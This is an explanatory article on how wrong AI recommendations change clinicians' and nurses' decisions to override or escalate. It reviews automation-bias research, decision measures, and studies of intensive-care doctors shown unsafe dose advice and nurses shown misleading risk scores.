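# How wrong AI advice changes professionals' decisions to escalate

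## Deferring, overriding and escalating: the terms and the measures

Many professionals now see a computer's recommendation before they decide what to do about a case. Hospital software scores patients' risk of getting worse, and nurses read the score beside the chart. Other programs mark suspicious areas on scans, or give a family a risk score while a child-protection worker is still on the telephone. These programs are sometimes wrong. Researchers in medicine, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have run experiments on how a wrong recommendation changes a person's decision, especially the decision to escalate, which means to move a case to a higher level of attention.

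Suppose a nurse on a night shift has a patient who had bowel surgery two days ago. His pulse and blood pressure are close to normal, so the ward's software, which works from those readings, rates him low risk. But he looks grey and a little confused to the nurse, who can defer, override or escalate. Deferring means adopting the machine's recommendation as one's own decision, in this case by leaving him on the usual four-hourly checks. Overriding means deciding against the recommendation, in this case by recording him as high risk.

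Escalation takes two forms. In a referral upward, the professional asks a second or more senior person to look at the case, as when a nurse rings the doctor on call. In a stepped-up response, the professional orders a more intensive action, such as a biopsy, an emergency call or, in child protection, an investigation. The difference matters most when the escalation is a mistake. A needless referral takes ten minutes of a colleague's time, and the colleague may well correct the error, but nobody can undo a needless biopsy. Some acts are both, as when a hospital's emergency team brings senior staff and intensive treatment to the bedside.

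Deferring and overriding describe how a decision relates to the software's advice, while escalating describes what happens to the case, so one decision can be both a deferral and an escalation. If the software advises calling the doctor, a nurse who calls is deferring. If it rates the patient "low risk", the same call may or may not be an override, because the nurse can think the rating is probably right and still call.

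### A rating and an escalation are different acts

Researchers judge advice and decisions against a reference answer, which is the answer a study counts as correct based on expert consensus, a test result or a later outcome. Wrong advice is a machine recommendation that conflicts with the reference answer. Score accuracy is how often a rating, grade or category matches the reference answer. Escalation decisions can be wrong in two ways. A missed escalation is a failure to escalate a case that should have been escalated, and an unnecessary escalation is the escalation of a case that did not need it.

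Score accuracy can be high even when escalation decisions are poor. Suppose that 5 of 100 patients will deteriorate overnight. A nurse who rates all 100 as low risk has a score accuracy of 95% but has missed all five. A doctor may also put a patient's chance of sepsis (a runaway response to infection) at one in ten, correctly tick "unlikely", and still order the blood test because one in ten is too high to ignore. The threshold for acting depends on things the rating leaves out, such as the harm a wrong decision could do and how the doctor on call reacted to the last overnight call.

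People also act against their own stated judgement. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco who received a false engine-fire message. Almost all of them shut an engine down, although the researchers had reminded them during preparation that five other indicators of a fire were available. Asking only for the pilots' opinions would not have revealed the problem. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

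The reference answer is also harder to establish for an escalation than for a rating. If the doctor comes and starts antibiotics, and the patient never gets worse, a study that judges calls by later outcomes will count this one as unnecessary, though it may be the reason he recovered.

### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation. In the 1990s computers were taking over cockpit work such as planning fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They used "automation bias" to mean the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, as a short cut instead of checking carefully. Writers now mostly use the term for the tendency behind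 those errors, which is to follow automated output and discount evidence against it.

The cockpit researchers divided the errors into two types. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as the pilots did with the false fire message. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The nurse who leaves the grey patient alone could be making either error, depending on what the screen shows. If it shows an explicit "low risk" and the nurse goes along with it, that is a commission error, even though the nurse takes no action. If the software displays only alarms and shows none, it is an omission error.

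In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, the psychologist Skitka measured both kinds with 80 undergraduates at a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and some gauges for 100 events that called for a button press. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told this half that the aid could miss things or give faulty directions, and that the other instruments were always right.

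On six events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students who had worked without one missed 0.18 of the same six, which is 41% against 3%. Six times the aid also gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, or 65%, and only one student followed none. (The report's discussion credits the aided group with 65% accuracy on the six unprompted events, but its own mean works out at 59%. The 65 looks like a stray from the other result.)

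The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, so blind trust does not quite explain their errors. Those who felt that it relieved them of monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Students with the aid still got more events right overall, 88.67 of 100 against 83.68 for the others, so a designer who looked only at the totals would have kept it. The students were earning course credit, and a joystick task took most of their attention, so the percentages should not be generalized far. The evidence from the pilots and the false fire message suggests, though, that the pattern does generalize.

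In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several ways to reduce these errors. Adding a second crew member reduced neither commission nor omission errors. Printing "Verify" with each directive did not help, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Students who were taught about both kinds of error beforehand followed 2.59 wrong directives out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they were no better at catching events that the aid failed to announce. The crew result matters for escalation because a second person protects the patient only if they examine the patient themselves. Skitka's co-pilots saw the same display with the same aid, and also had a sheet of multiplication problems to complete.

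The opposite failure is ignoring correct advice, which human-factors researchers call disuse. Frequent false alarms are a common cause. A related term, algorithm aversion, means trusting an algorithm less than a human even after being shown that the algorithm is more accurate. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight names only the first failure, automation bias (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against automation bias may lead people to discount good output as well. Nurses who have learned to distrust the software will follow less wrong advice but also reject more correct advice, so a study that counts only how often they follow wrong advice will record an improvement.

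### Following wrong advice, and the unaided baseline

The simplest measure is the rate of following wrong advice, the share of wrong recommendations that people adopt. On its own, it nearly always overstates the AI's effect, because a person who errs after wrong advice might have erred without it.

In an invented example, fifty nurses assess the surgical patient, and the reference answer is to escalate. Each first records an independent judgement, which is a professional's decision about a case without having seen the AI's advice on it. Forty would call the doctor and ten would not. The software then displays its low rating and everyone decides again. This time twenty would not call the doctor, made up of the original ten and ten who changed their minds.

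The rate of following wrong advice is 20 out of 50, or 40%. The rate of switching from a right first answer to a wrong one is 10 out of 40, or 25%, because only the 40 nurses who were right at first could make that switch. The error rate rose from 20% to 40%, so the advice accounts for 20 percentage points. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Reporting only that 40% of nurses followed the software into error would attribute twice as much harm to the software as it caused.

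In Skitka's experiment, the omission result is strong because unaided students faced the same six events and missed almost none. The commission result has no such comparison because, as Skitka explains, without an aid there is no directive to follow. The missing comparison hardly matters for a gauge in its normal range, since few people would press the button unprompted. It matters more in medicine and child protection, where experienced people often get hard cases wrong on their own. A wrong diagnosis suggested by a program may be one that half the doctors already had in mind.

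Aviation Today also mentions a separate experiment on engine shutdowns that did have a comparison group. 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews using traditional paper checklists. The equipment can therefore account for at most 50 of the 75 percentage points.

A single decision cannot show whether automation bias affected it. Laux and Ruschemeier make this point about lawsuits, where a court usually has one bad outcome to examine and no way of knowing what the same official would have decided without the machine. Evidence of automation bias comes from comparing many decisions on the same cases, made by people with and without advice or, in other studies, by people and by models. The unaided decisions may come from the same people before they see the advice or from a comparable group who never see it.

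The baseline matters just as much when the AI is accurate. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez concludes that researchers should measure assisted and unassisted clinicians directly rather than inferring a benefit from the model's accuracy.

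### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. In the usual procedure, which *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes, the person gives a first estimate, receives somebody else's and then gives a final one. The measure is the share of the distance that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

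A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of someone who first says 150, hears 163 and settles on 155. They moved 5 of a possible 13, which is a weight of 0.38. A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 40%, sees the software's estimate of 10% and settles on 25% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

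The average weight people give to advice commonly falls between 0.2 and 0.3, according to Himmelstein and Budescu. Psychologists tend to read that as stubbornness, because people usually do better when they meet an equally good, independent adviser halfway. But the average may not describe any individual. In Himmelstein and Budescu's model, people decline the advice, adopt it whole or compromise. If three doctors out of ten adopt the machine's figure and seven ignore it, the mean weight is 0.3, although none of them moved 30% of the way towards it. If the advice is wrong, three estimates are badly wrong and seven are unaffected, which has very different consequences for patients than ten estimates that are each a little off.

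The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so it gives the same weight to a move towards the truth as to a move away from it. It also breaks down when the first estimate and the advice are the same, because the denominator is zero. And it suits numerical estimates, but whether to ring the doctor is a choice between categories. If the doctor who went from 40% to 25% orders the scan at any risk above 30%, the advice has cancelled a scan. A colleague with the same first estimate, advice and final estimate who acts at 20% still orders it. Their weights of advice are identical, but if the patient needed the scan, the first doctor has missed an escalation.

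### Telling cases apart and being ready to act

The basic measures for yes-or-no decisions are two rates with different denominators. The missed-escalation rate is the share of cases needing escalation that were not escalated. The unnecessary-escalation rate is the share of cases not needing escalation that were escalated. If 5 of 100 patients need the doctor, a missed rate of 20% means that the doctor is not called for one of those 5, and an unnecessary rate of 20% means that the doctor is called for 19 of the other 95.

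Anyone can bring one of these rates to zero by calling about every patient or about none. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions made on uncertain evidence, addresses this by measuring a person's ability to tell cases apart separately from their readiness to act. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is a standard guide to the arithmetic.

The theory pictures each patient as producing some amount of worry in the nurse. Patients who need help produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, and in the simplest version each forms a bell curve of the same width. The nurse escalates whenever the worry passes a certain point. The hit rate, H, is the share of patients needing escalation who get it, so it equals one minus the missed-escalation rate. The false-alarm rate, F, is the unnecessary-escalation rate under its older name. A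 function written z turns each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(40%) is −0.253. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the two curves and measures how well the nurse can tell cases apart. At 0, the nurse does no better than chance. The second, the criterion, measures how readily the nurse escalates. It is 0 when the nurse's cut-off lies midway between the curves, positive when the nurse is slow to escalate and negative when the nurse is quick to escalate.

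A worked example from McMaster University takes a hit rate (H) of 80% and a false-alarm rate (F) of 40%, which gives d′ = 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.095. The table uses these rates for the first nurse and adds two invented comparisons, each with 100 patients who need escalation and 100 who do not. The percentage correct is one half plus half the difference between H and F, a formula that teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give alongside d′.

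| | Escalated, of 100 who needed it | Escalated, of 100 who did not | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse, unaided | 80 | 40 | 70% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Second nurse, unaided | 60 | 20 | 70% | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| First nurse, after wrong "low risk" ratings on some sick patients | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.00 |

The two unaided nurses are equally accurate and equally good at telling sick patients from well ones, but one misses 20 sick patients and the other misses 40. The second nurse is less inclined to call the doctor, and so also makes 20 fewer needless calls.

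In the third row, the software's advice has led the first nurse to drop 20 correct escalations but none of the needless ones, so both d′ and the percentage correct fall. If the software had instead rated every patient, sick or well, a little too low, it could have made the first nurse perform like the second. Accuracy would stay at 70% and d′ at 1.10, but the number of missed escalations would double. Only c, or a direct count of the missed cases, would show the change. A manager can make up for a uniform shift by telling staff to ring sooner, but that instruction won't identify the particular patients the software has mislabelled.

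A nurse who escalates all ten sick patients has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite, so researchers with small samples have to adjust rates of 0% or 100% slightly inwards before they can calculate d′ or c. A study also has to include both patients who need help and patients who don't. If researchers show wrong advice only on patients who need help, they have no false-alarm rate and can calculate neither measure.

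## Intensive-care doctors shown unsafe drug doses

Sepsis often lowers a patient's blood pressure. Intensive-care doctors raise it with fluid through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that tighten the blood vessels. Too little of either starves the organs of blood, while too much can flood the lungs or strain the heart, and nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient. Several research groups have built programs that recommend treatment, but hospitals have adopted none of them, according to Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*.

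Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested what doctors would do if an AI program recommended a dangerous dose. They brought 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, to a simulation suite at Imperial College London, which had a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a large screen for the AI. A researcher played the bedside nurse.

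Each doctor saw six patients. For each one, the doctor examined the mannequin, read the notes and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 10 and said whether they wanted support from a senior colleague, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. After the doctor had made these independent judgements, the screen showed the AI's doses with four kinds of explanation. The doctor rated their agreement and answered the questions about dose, confidence and help again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the AI's doses if the patient were about to receive them automatically, since a doctor might disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

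The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The order varied, but the first was always safe so that every doctor began with some trust in the system. The doctors were told beforehand that the AI had done well on past records and had not yet been tested on new patients. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, the team's preprint (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), lists the doses. In the table, fluid is in millilitres per hour and noradrenaline in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

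| Patient | Safe: fluid | Safe: noradrenaline | Unsafe: fluid | Unsafe: noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 50, pneumonia | 900 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Woman, 84, urinary infection | 70 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Woman, 42, new infection after a week on a ventilator | 50 | 0.04 | 100 | 0.54 |
| Man, 63, surgery for a perforated bowel | 236 | 0.38 | 20 | 0 |
| Woman, 33, infected heart valves | 30 | 0.02 | 278 | 0.47 |
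| Man, 29, flesh-destroying skin infection | 0 | 0.19 | 377 | 0.02 |

Most of the unsafe doses are far from appropriate. The woman with infected heart valves was on 0.04 of noradrenaline, and the unsafe advice was to give her nearly twelve times as much, which would have worsened the fluid on her lungs. The man with the perforated bowel was on 0.34, with the dose rising, and the unsafe advice was to stop the drug.

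The reference answer is the researchers' own label, because no test result can settle whether a dose is safe in sepsis. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that when they piloted the cases on other doctors, 93% of the doctors' ratings agreed with the labels. The idea of an unsafe dose came from an earlier project, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, in which Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards of over- and under-dosing and looked for them in hospital records. One hazard was giving a patient with very low blood pressure no vasopressor and almost no fluid. Clinicians had done this at 54% of the recorded moments when pressure was that low. Some of them presumably had reasons that the records leave out, so a dose that looks dangerous in the records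 may not be a mistake.

### Which doses the doctors would have stopped

The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Across 76 unsafe and 152 safe trials (a trial is one doctor seeing one patient), that is 63 unsafe doses and 44 safe ones. Counting a stopped unsafe dose as a hit and a stopped safe dose as a false alarm gives

d′ = z(83%) − z(29%) = 0.954 − (−0.553) ≈ 1.5

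The criterion c is about −0.2, a slight leaning towards stopping. The doctors could tell safe from unsafe advice well, though not as well as the table might suggest, and 41% of the doses they would have stopped were safe.

That share depends on how often the advice is wrong. One recommendation in three was unsafe in this study, and a hospital would be very unlikely to install such a system. If one in a hundred were unsafe and doctors reacted the same way, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. But doctors might well react differently to a system that was nearly always right.

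Some of the 44 decisions to stop a safe dose may also have been reasonable. In the eye-tracking analysis, doctors' first fluid prescriptions differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml per hour. With practice varying that much, a cautious doctor could reasonably refuse to let a machine give 900 ml in an hour. If some of the 44 decisions were defensible, a d′ of 1.5 understates how well the doctors did.

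The abstract gives a higher figure, with 92% of clinicians rejecting unsafe recommendations and 29% rejecting safe ones. But the 92% includes doctors who would have let the dose run and asked for a senior opinion, whereas the 29% counts only doctors who would have stopped it. Doctors asked for help on 36% of the safe trials, so the matching figure for safe advice must be between 36% and 65%, depending on how far the requests and the stops overlapped. The abstract's two figures would give a d′ of about 2.0. Counting requests for help in both would give a d′ between 1.0 and 1.8, so it's unclear whether including them improves on 1.5.

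### When the doctors asked for help

Before they saw any advice, doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of trials. Afterwards they wanted one in 57% of trials with unsafe advice and 36% of trials with safe advice. Only the rise after unsafe advice was statistically significant.

Because the study had twice as many safe trials as unsafe ones, the overall rate after advice was

(76 × 57% + 152 × 36%) / 228 ≈ 43%

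Requests rose only from about 91 to 98 in 228 trials, but a gap of 21 percentage points opened between the request rates on unsafe and safe trials. The advice therefore changed which cases doctors asked about more than how often they asked. If the 40% applied equally to both kinds of trial beforehand, requests rose from about 30 to 43 on the unsafe trials and fell from about 61 to 55 on the safe ones, so the fall offset nearly half of the rise.

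On these percentages, the overall rate of requests for senior help would drop below the original 40% if fewer than about one recommendation in five were unsafe. This projection relies on the small fall in requests after safe advice, which may be chance. If that fall is real, a hospital with a mostly reliable system would see fewer calls to senior staff, and its managers could not tell from the total whether the remaining calls were about the right patients.

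The 40% is a weak baseline for measuring the effect of unsafe advice because it pools all 228 trials. The rate of requests before advice on the 76 unsafe trials alone might have been higher or lower, particularly as each doctor's first case, when the suite and the task were new, was always a safe one. The significance test also treats the 40% and the 57% as coming from separate groups, although both include the same 76 trials. The team has posted its data, so anyone could calculate the pre-advice rate for the unsafe trials.

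The study also had no group that answered the questions twice without seeing advice in between. Doctors may want more or less help after another minute of thought, whatever the advice. This weakens any claim that AI advice raises or lowers requests for help compared with no advice. It is much less of a problem for the 21-point gap between 57% and 36%, the study's most reliable escalation result, because the doctors had reconsidered in both cases.

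The figures don't show whether the requests were justified. The researchers labelled the doses as safe or unsafe but did not decide which patients needed a senior doctor, so there is no rate of missed or unnecessary escalation. For example, the 29-year-old with the skin infection was deteriorating while he waited for a scan and a surgeon, so calling a senior doctor about him would be sensible even if the AI's doses were perfect.

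### Referral upward as a safeguard

Festor and colleagues count a request for a senior opinion as protection because they reason that the senior would most likely have rejected the dose. Assuming the 92% refers to requests made after the advice, the percentages mean that doctors would have stopped the dose in 63 of the 76 unsafe trials, and would have either stopped it or asked for help in 70. Requests therefore covered 7 of the 13 unsafe doses that would otherwise have gone ahead, leaving 6 that would have been given without a senior opinion.

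Doctors asked for help 43 times after unsafe advice, and 36 of those requests came from doctors who would have stopped the dose anyway. Doctors who would have stopped it asked 57% of the time (36 of 63), and doctors who would have let it continue asked 54% of the time (7 of 13). So the doctors who accepted the unsafe dose were no more likely to ask than the others. Their requests would still have been useful, but they seem to reflect a general readiness to ask more than a suspicion about the dose.

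The prescriptions were more encouraging. Unsafe advice clearly shifted the noradrenaline doses that the group as a whole prescribed for the 84-year-old woman, but the shift seemed to disappear among doctors who did not ask for help. The team concludes that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be the ones who wanted a second opinion.

Seniority made the largest difference. Junior doctors, with under five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, and seniors 28%. The preprint gives 65% and 25%, which, for 17 juniors and 21 seniors, matches the 98 requests made after advice. The published percentages imply about 106 requests, more than the count at either stage, before or after advice, so they may include doctors who asked at either point. These are overall rates, so they show that juniors asked more often, but not that the AI caused them to.

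The researchers treated all 228 trials as independent, although each doctor contributed six and whether someone asks for help is largely a personal habit. This makes the difference between juniors and seniors look more certain than it is, but it would probably survive a stricter test. Even if each doctor's six trials counted as one observation, a 42-point gap between groups of 17 and 21 doctors would be nearly three standard errors wide. Treating the trials as independent probably matters less for the comparison of unsafe with safe advice, because every doctor saw both kinds.

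Juniors would have stopped 79% of the unsafe doses and seniors 83%. Including doses they would have asked a colleague about, the figures are 94% and 91%. Neither difference between juniors and seniors was statistically significant. Juniors would have let two unsafe doses through without asking anyone, and seniors four. Seniors were slightly more likely to reject an unsafe dose, but much less likely to involve a colleague when they didn't.

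Nobody in the simulation answered the requests for senior help, so the study doesn't show whether asking would have protected patients. The seniors in the study missed 17% of the unsafe doses. If the senior on call did no better, one of the seven doses that depended on a referral would probably still have reached the patient. More could have done so if the senior only glanced at the same screen, as Skitka's co-pilots did. Asking for help was also easy in the simulation. On a real night shift it means waking someone up, and a junior who has already called twice may decide to manage alone.

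In one of each doctor's two unsafe trials, the nurse followed a script to try to change the doctor's mind, questioning the decision up to three times. If the doctor had decided to stop the dose, the nurse said that the AI had seen thousands more patients, that there was no point in having new technology without using it, and that the family might complain if staff had gone against the AI. If the doctor had decided to let the dose run, the nurse argued the other way, asking, for instance, how anyone could know that the AI had seen a patient like this one.

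In 36 of the 38 trials the doctor's decision stayed the same. In the other two, the nurse persuaded a junior doctor to accept an unsafe dose that the doctor had first stopped. The nurse did not persuade any doctor to stop a dose they had accepted, but few doctors can have accepted one, since only 13 of all 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead. Two changes are also too few to estimate a rate. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a colleague who speaks up at the bedside will correct a doctor who has accepted bad advice.

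### How far the doses moved and where the doctors looked

Doctors changed their prescription after seeing the AI's doses in 46% of trials. On average, they changed fluid by 80 ml per hour and noradrenaline by 0.01 after safe advice, and fluid by 40 ml per hour and noradrenaline by 0.08 after unsafe advice. The 0.08 change is almost the whole dose that the safe advice recommended for the 84-year-old woman. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the AI's figure that doctors covered. It did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, but covering the same share of a larger distance means a larger change in dose.

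In the eye-tracking group, final noradrenaline prescriptions were still 0.30 away from the unsafe recommendation on average. Given a movement of 0.08, this suggests that doctors moved very roughly a fifth of the way towards it. They may all have moved slightly towards the dangerous dose, or about one in five may have adopted it outright. The second possibility would fit the finding that doctors would not have stopped 17% of unsafe doses, but it can't be confirmed from averages.

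Again, no group reconsidered without advice, so second thoughts could account for part of the change. An earlier experiment by the same team makes it unlikely that they account for all of it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written cases each, some with no advice. Compared with doctors who saw the same patients unaided, those who saw an AI's doses prescribed amounts that differed by 90 ml of fluid per hour and 0.05 of noradrenaline. Adding an explanation made no real difference. The experiment was about doses, so the referral figures still have no comparison with unaided doctors.

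Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked, with usable data from 19 of the 38. Their eyes settled on the AI screen about 960 times in unsafe trials and 700 times in safe ones. In the unsafe trials they looked more at the recommendation itself, but not significantly more at the explanations, the chart, the monitor or the mannequin.

Festor and colleagues saw no outward sign that the doctors were trying to "debug" the advice. That may be less worrying than it sounds, because the doctors had examined the patient a few minutes earlier and had already chosen a dose, so they had little reason to check the chart again when the recommendation was eight times as much. The explanations could not have helped much either, because the researchers showed the same ones with the safe and the unsafe dose for each patient. The study also had only 19 participants, just a third of them senior, so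 the analysis could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Mistakes that are harder to see

Nagendran and colleagues chose "deliberately extreme" unsafe doses to find a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. The 17% of unsafe doses that would have gone ahead is therefore closer to a minimum than to a typical rate. Doctors would find it harder to catch a software recommendation for a plausible but inferior treatment.

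*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), a larger trial by a different group, looked at that kind of mistake in 228 American critical-care doctors. Each doctor chose treatments for four to six difficult written cases drawn from real patients, with AI advice on all but one. The advice came from a working model that beat the original doctors' decisions across thousands of past patients but was weak on cases like these. Five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's output.

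Doctors without advice chose one of the top-rated treatments 47.1% of the time. Always following the model's single recommendation would have done so 31.8% of the time. Doctors who saw that recommendation chose a top-rated treatment 56.3% of the time, which was not significantly different from doctors without advice, so by this measure the poor advice did no harm.

But the doctors did adopt the AI's advice. They chose exactly the treatment it recommended in 26.8% of decisions, while unaided doctors chose the same treatment in 8.0%, and the increase was not significantly different for good and poor recommendations. This is far from the 83% and 29% in the simulation. The doctors' results held up because many others chose a plan one step away from the AI's, such as a little more or less fluid, or one vasopressor instead of none. When the advice was poor, these neighbouring plans were far more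 likely to be among the best treatments than plans further away.

Another group of doctors saw only a list of treatments to avoid. When the model's list wrongly included good options, these doctors chose a listed treatment in 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% among unaided doctors.

Sivaraman and colleagues also accounted for differences in doctors' ability and case difficulty, which the London team did not. But Sivaraman and colleagues did not ask whether the doctors wanted a second opinion, so the only evidence that wrong advice leads doctors to escalate comes from doses that most doctors could see were wrong.

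## Nurses watching for patients who are getting worse

Ward nurses are mainly responsible for calling for help when a patient gets worse. Most doctors can see that a dose is far too high, but a wrong risk score is harder to spot. A score of 15% is sensible for some patients, so a nurse can only tell that it is wrong for this one by judging the patient. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) measured how misleading scores affect that judgement.

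The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The task imitated remote monitoring, according to *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Ohio State University's press release on the study. Each participant worked through ten past cases on a screen that showed the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. In one condition they saw only this information. In the others, the software added a predicted percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, annotations marking the relevant data, or both. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the rest as good performance.

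### When the prediction misled

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the three researchers' article for general readers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The article puts the bottom of the scale at 1.

The article doesn't give the formula behind its percentages, but a loss of more than 100% could make sense in at least two ways. The percentages may describe error. If a nurse rates an emergency patient 7, three points below the top of the scale, doing 100% worse would mean a rating of 4, six points below the top. Or they may describe the gap between ratings for emergencies and other patients. If a nurse averages 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a 100% loss closes the gap, and a 120% loss leaves the nurse slightly more worried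 about the patients who aren't emergencies. On either reading, misleading predictions hurt nurses' performance more than accurate ones helped it.

Some of the losses came on patients whom the algorithm judged badly but nurses without AI judged correctly with little trouble. Participants who saw a misleading prediction for one of these patients consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Since unaided participants had handled the same kind of case well, most of these errors can be attributed to the prediction.

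Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support what the software predicted. On their own, annotations helped and harmed in the same pattern as the predictions, but less strongly. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo thinks "swept everything else away". Rayo may be right, but the study can't show whether a less prominent display would have done less harm, because all the predictions used the bar.

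Morey and colleagues conclude from follow-on analyses that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. They think the software changed how participants thought about the patient, and that participants were not being lazy or consciously handing the decision over. It is hard to be sure of that from ratings, since a participant who was persuaded and one who compromised between their own judgement and the software's prediction could both write down a 5.

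Students made up 97% of the sample, so the results are weak evidence about experienced nurses. Experience seems to improve unaided judgement. AONL's *Study: Nurse concern reliably predicts deterioration*, a notice from an American organisation of nurse leaders, describes research at the Mayo Clinic covering 3,551 hospital stays, in which nurses scored their own worry on a five-point scale. Nurses with more than a year's experience had an accuracy of 79%, compared with 68% for those with less. The 12 licensed nurses in the sample are too few to show whether experience also protects against a misleading score. The study is also limited by its use of only ten patients. With 462 participants, the ratings of each case are precise, but the "most misleading" predictions can only have concerned a few of those patients.

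### Testing people and software together

The study used joint activity testing, a method the Ohio State group has developed since 2020. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as measuring how well people and a machine perform together as the challenge to them increases. The researchers picked patients on whom the algorithm ranged from very good to very misleading, had people judge the patients with and without the algorithm, and compared the results at each point in the range. The group graphs such results to find where performance collapses.

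They propose two minimum requirements for testing AI in safety-critical work. Testers should measure how people and AI perform together, and include cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly. They also want the results for each type of case kept separate, because an average can hide the harm.

Some rough arithmetic shows how. Take the midpoints of the published ranges, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, and assume that both are measured against the same baseline and that every prediction is either very good or very misleading. If m is the share of misleading predictions, then

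average change = 60(1 − m) − 108m = 60 − 168m

The average effect of the predictions on nurses' judgments stays positive until about 36% of them are misleading. When 10% are misleading, the average gain is 43%. A hospital could accurately report that gain even though nurses' judgments would be far worse for one patient in ten than without the software.

The average also gives every point on the scale equal weight. An accurate prediction that lowers a nurse's concern about a healthy patient from 2 to 1 counts as an improvement, even though the patient's care doesn't change. A misleading prediction that lowers concern about a collapsing patient from 8 to 5 may lead to the patient's death.

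The researchers acknowledge that joint testing is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored records. It also requires someone to know which cases will mislead the software. Joint testing shows how much damage a misleading prediction does but not how often a ward will encounter one, and a hospital needs to know both.

### From a concern rating to an emergency call

Concern is reasonable to measure because hospitals act on it. Many have rapid response teams, which come to the bedside when a ward patient deteriorates. Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, studied nurses' worry as a reason for calling these teams. At the Mayo Clinic, worry predicted deterioration better than most published early warning scores. A high rating in the Ohio State study therefore represents the kind of concern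 that would lead a nurse to call for emergency help.

But participants did not call anyone, and neither the article nor the press release links any point on the scale to a call, so there is no rate of missed or unnecessary escalation. A 6 might have meant "ring now" to one participant and "look again in half an hour" to another. The headline percentages also combine too little concern for an emergency patient with too much for a stable one, although these errors have very different consequences.

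The ratings also had no consequences for participants. A participant who gave a stable patient a 9 did not call out a team unnecessarily or have to face that team afterwards. Real nurses do think about this, as the title of *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, a study of Canadian ward nurses, suggests. In it, Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025) name late calls to the rapid response team as one reason why patients still deteriorate in hospitals that have one. If nurses are already reluctant to call, a misleading low score gives them a reason not to, while a misleading high score may not be enough to make them call. My guess is that the same shift in concern causes more missed escalations on a ward than the ratings suggest, and fewer unnecessary ones.

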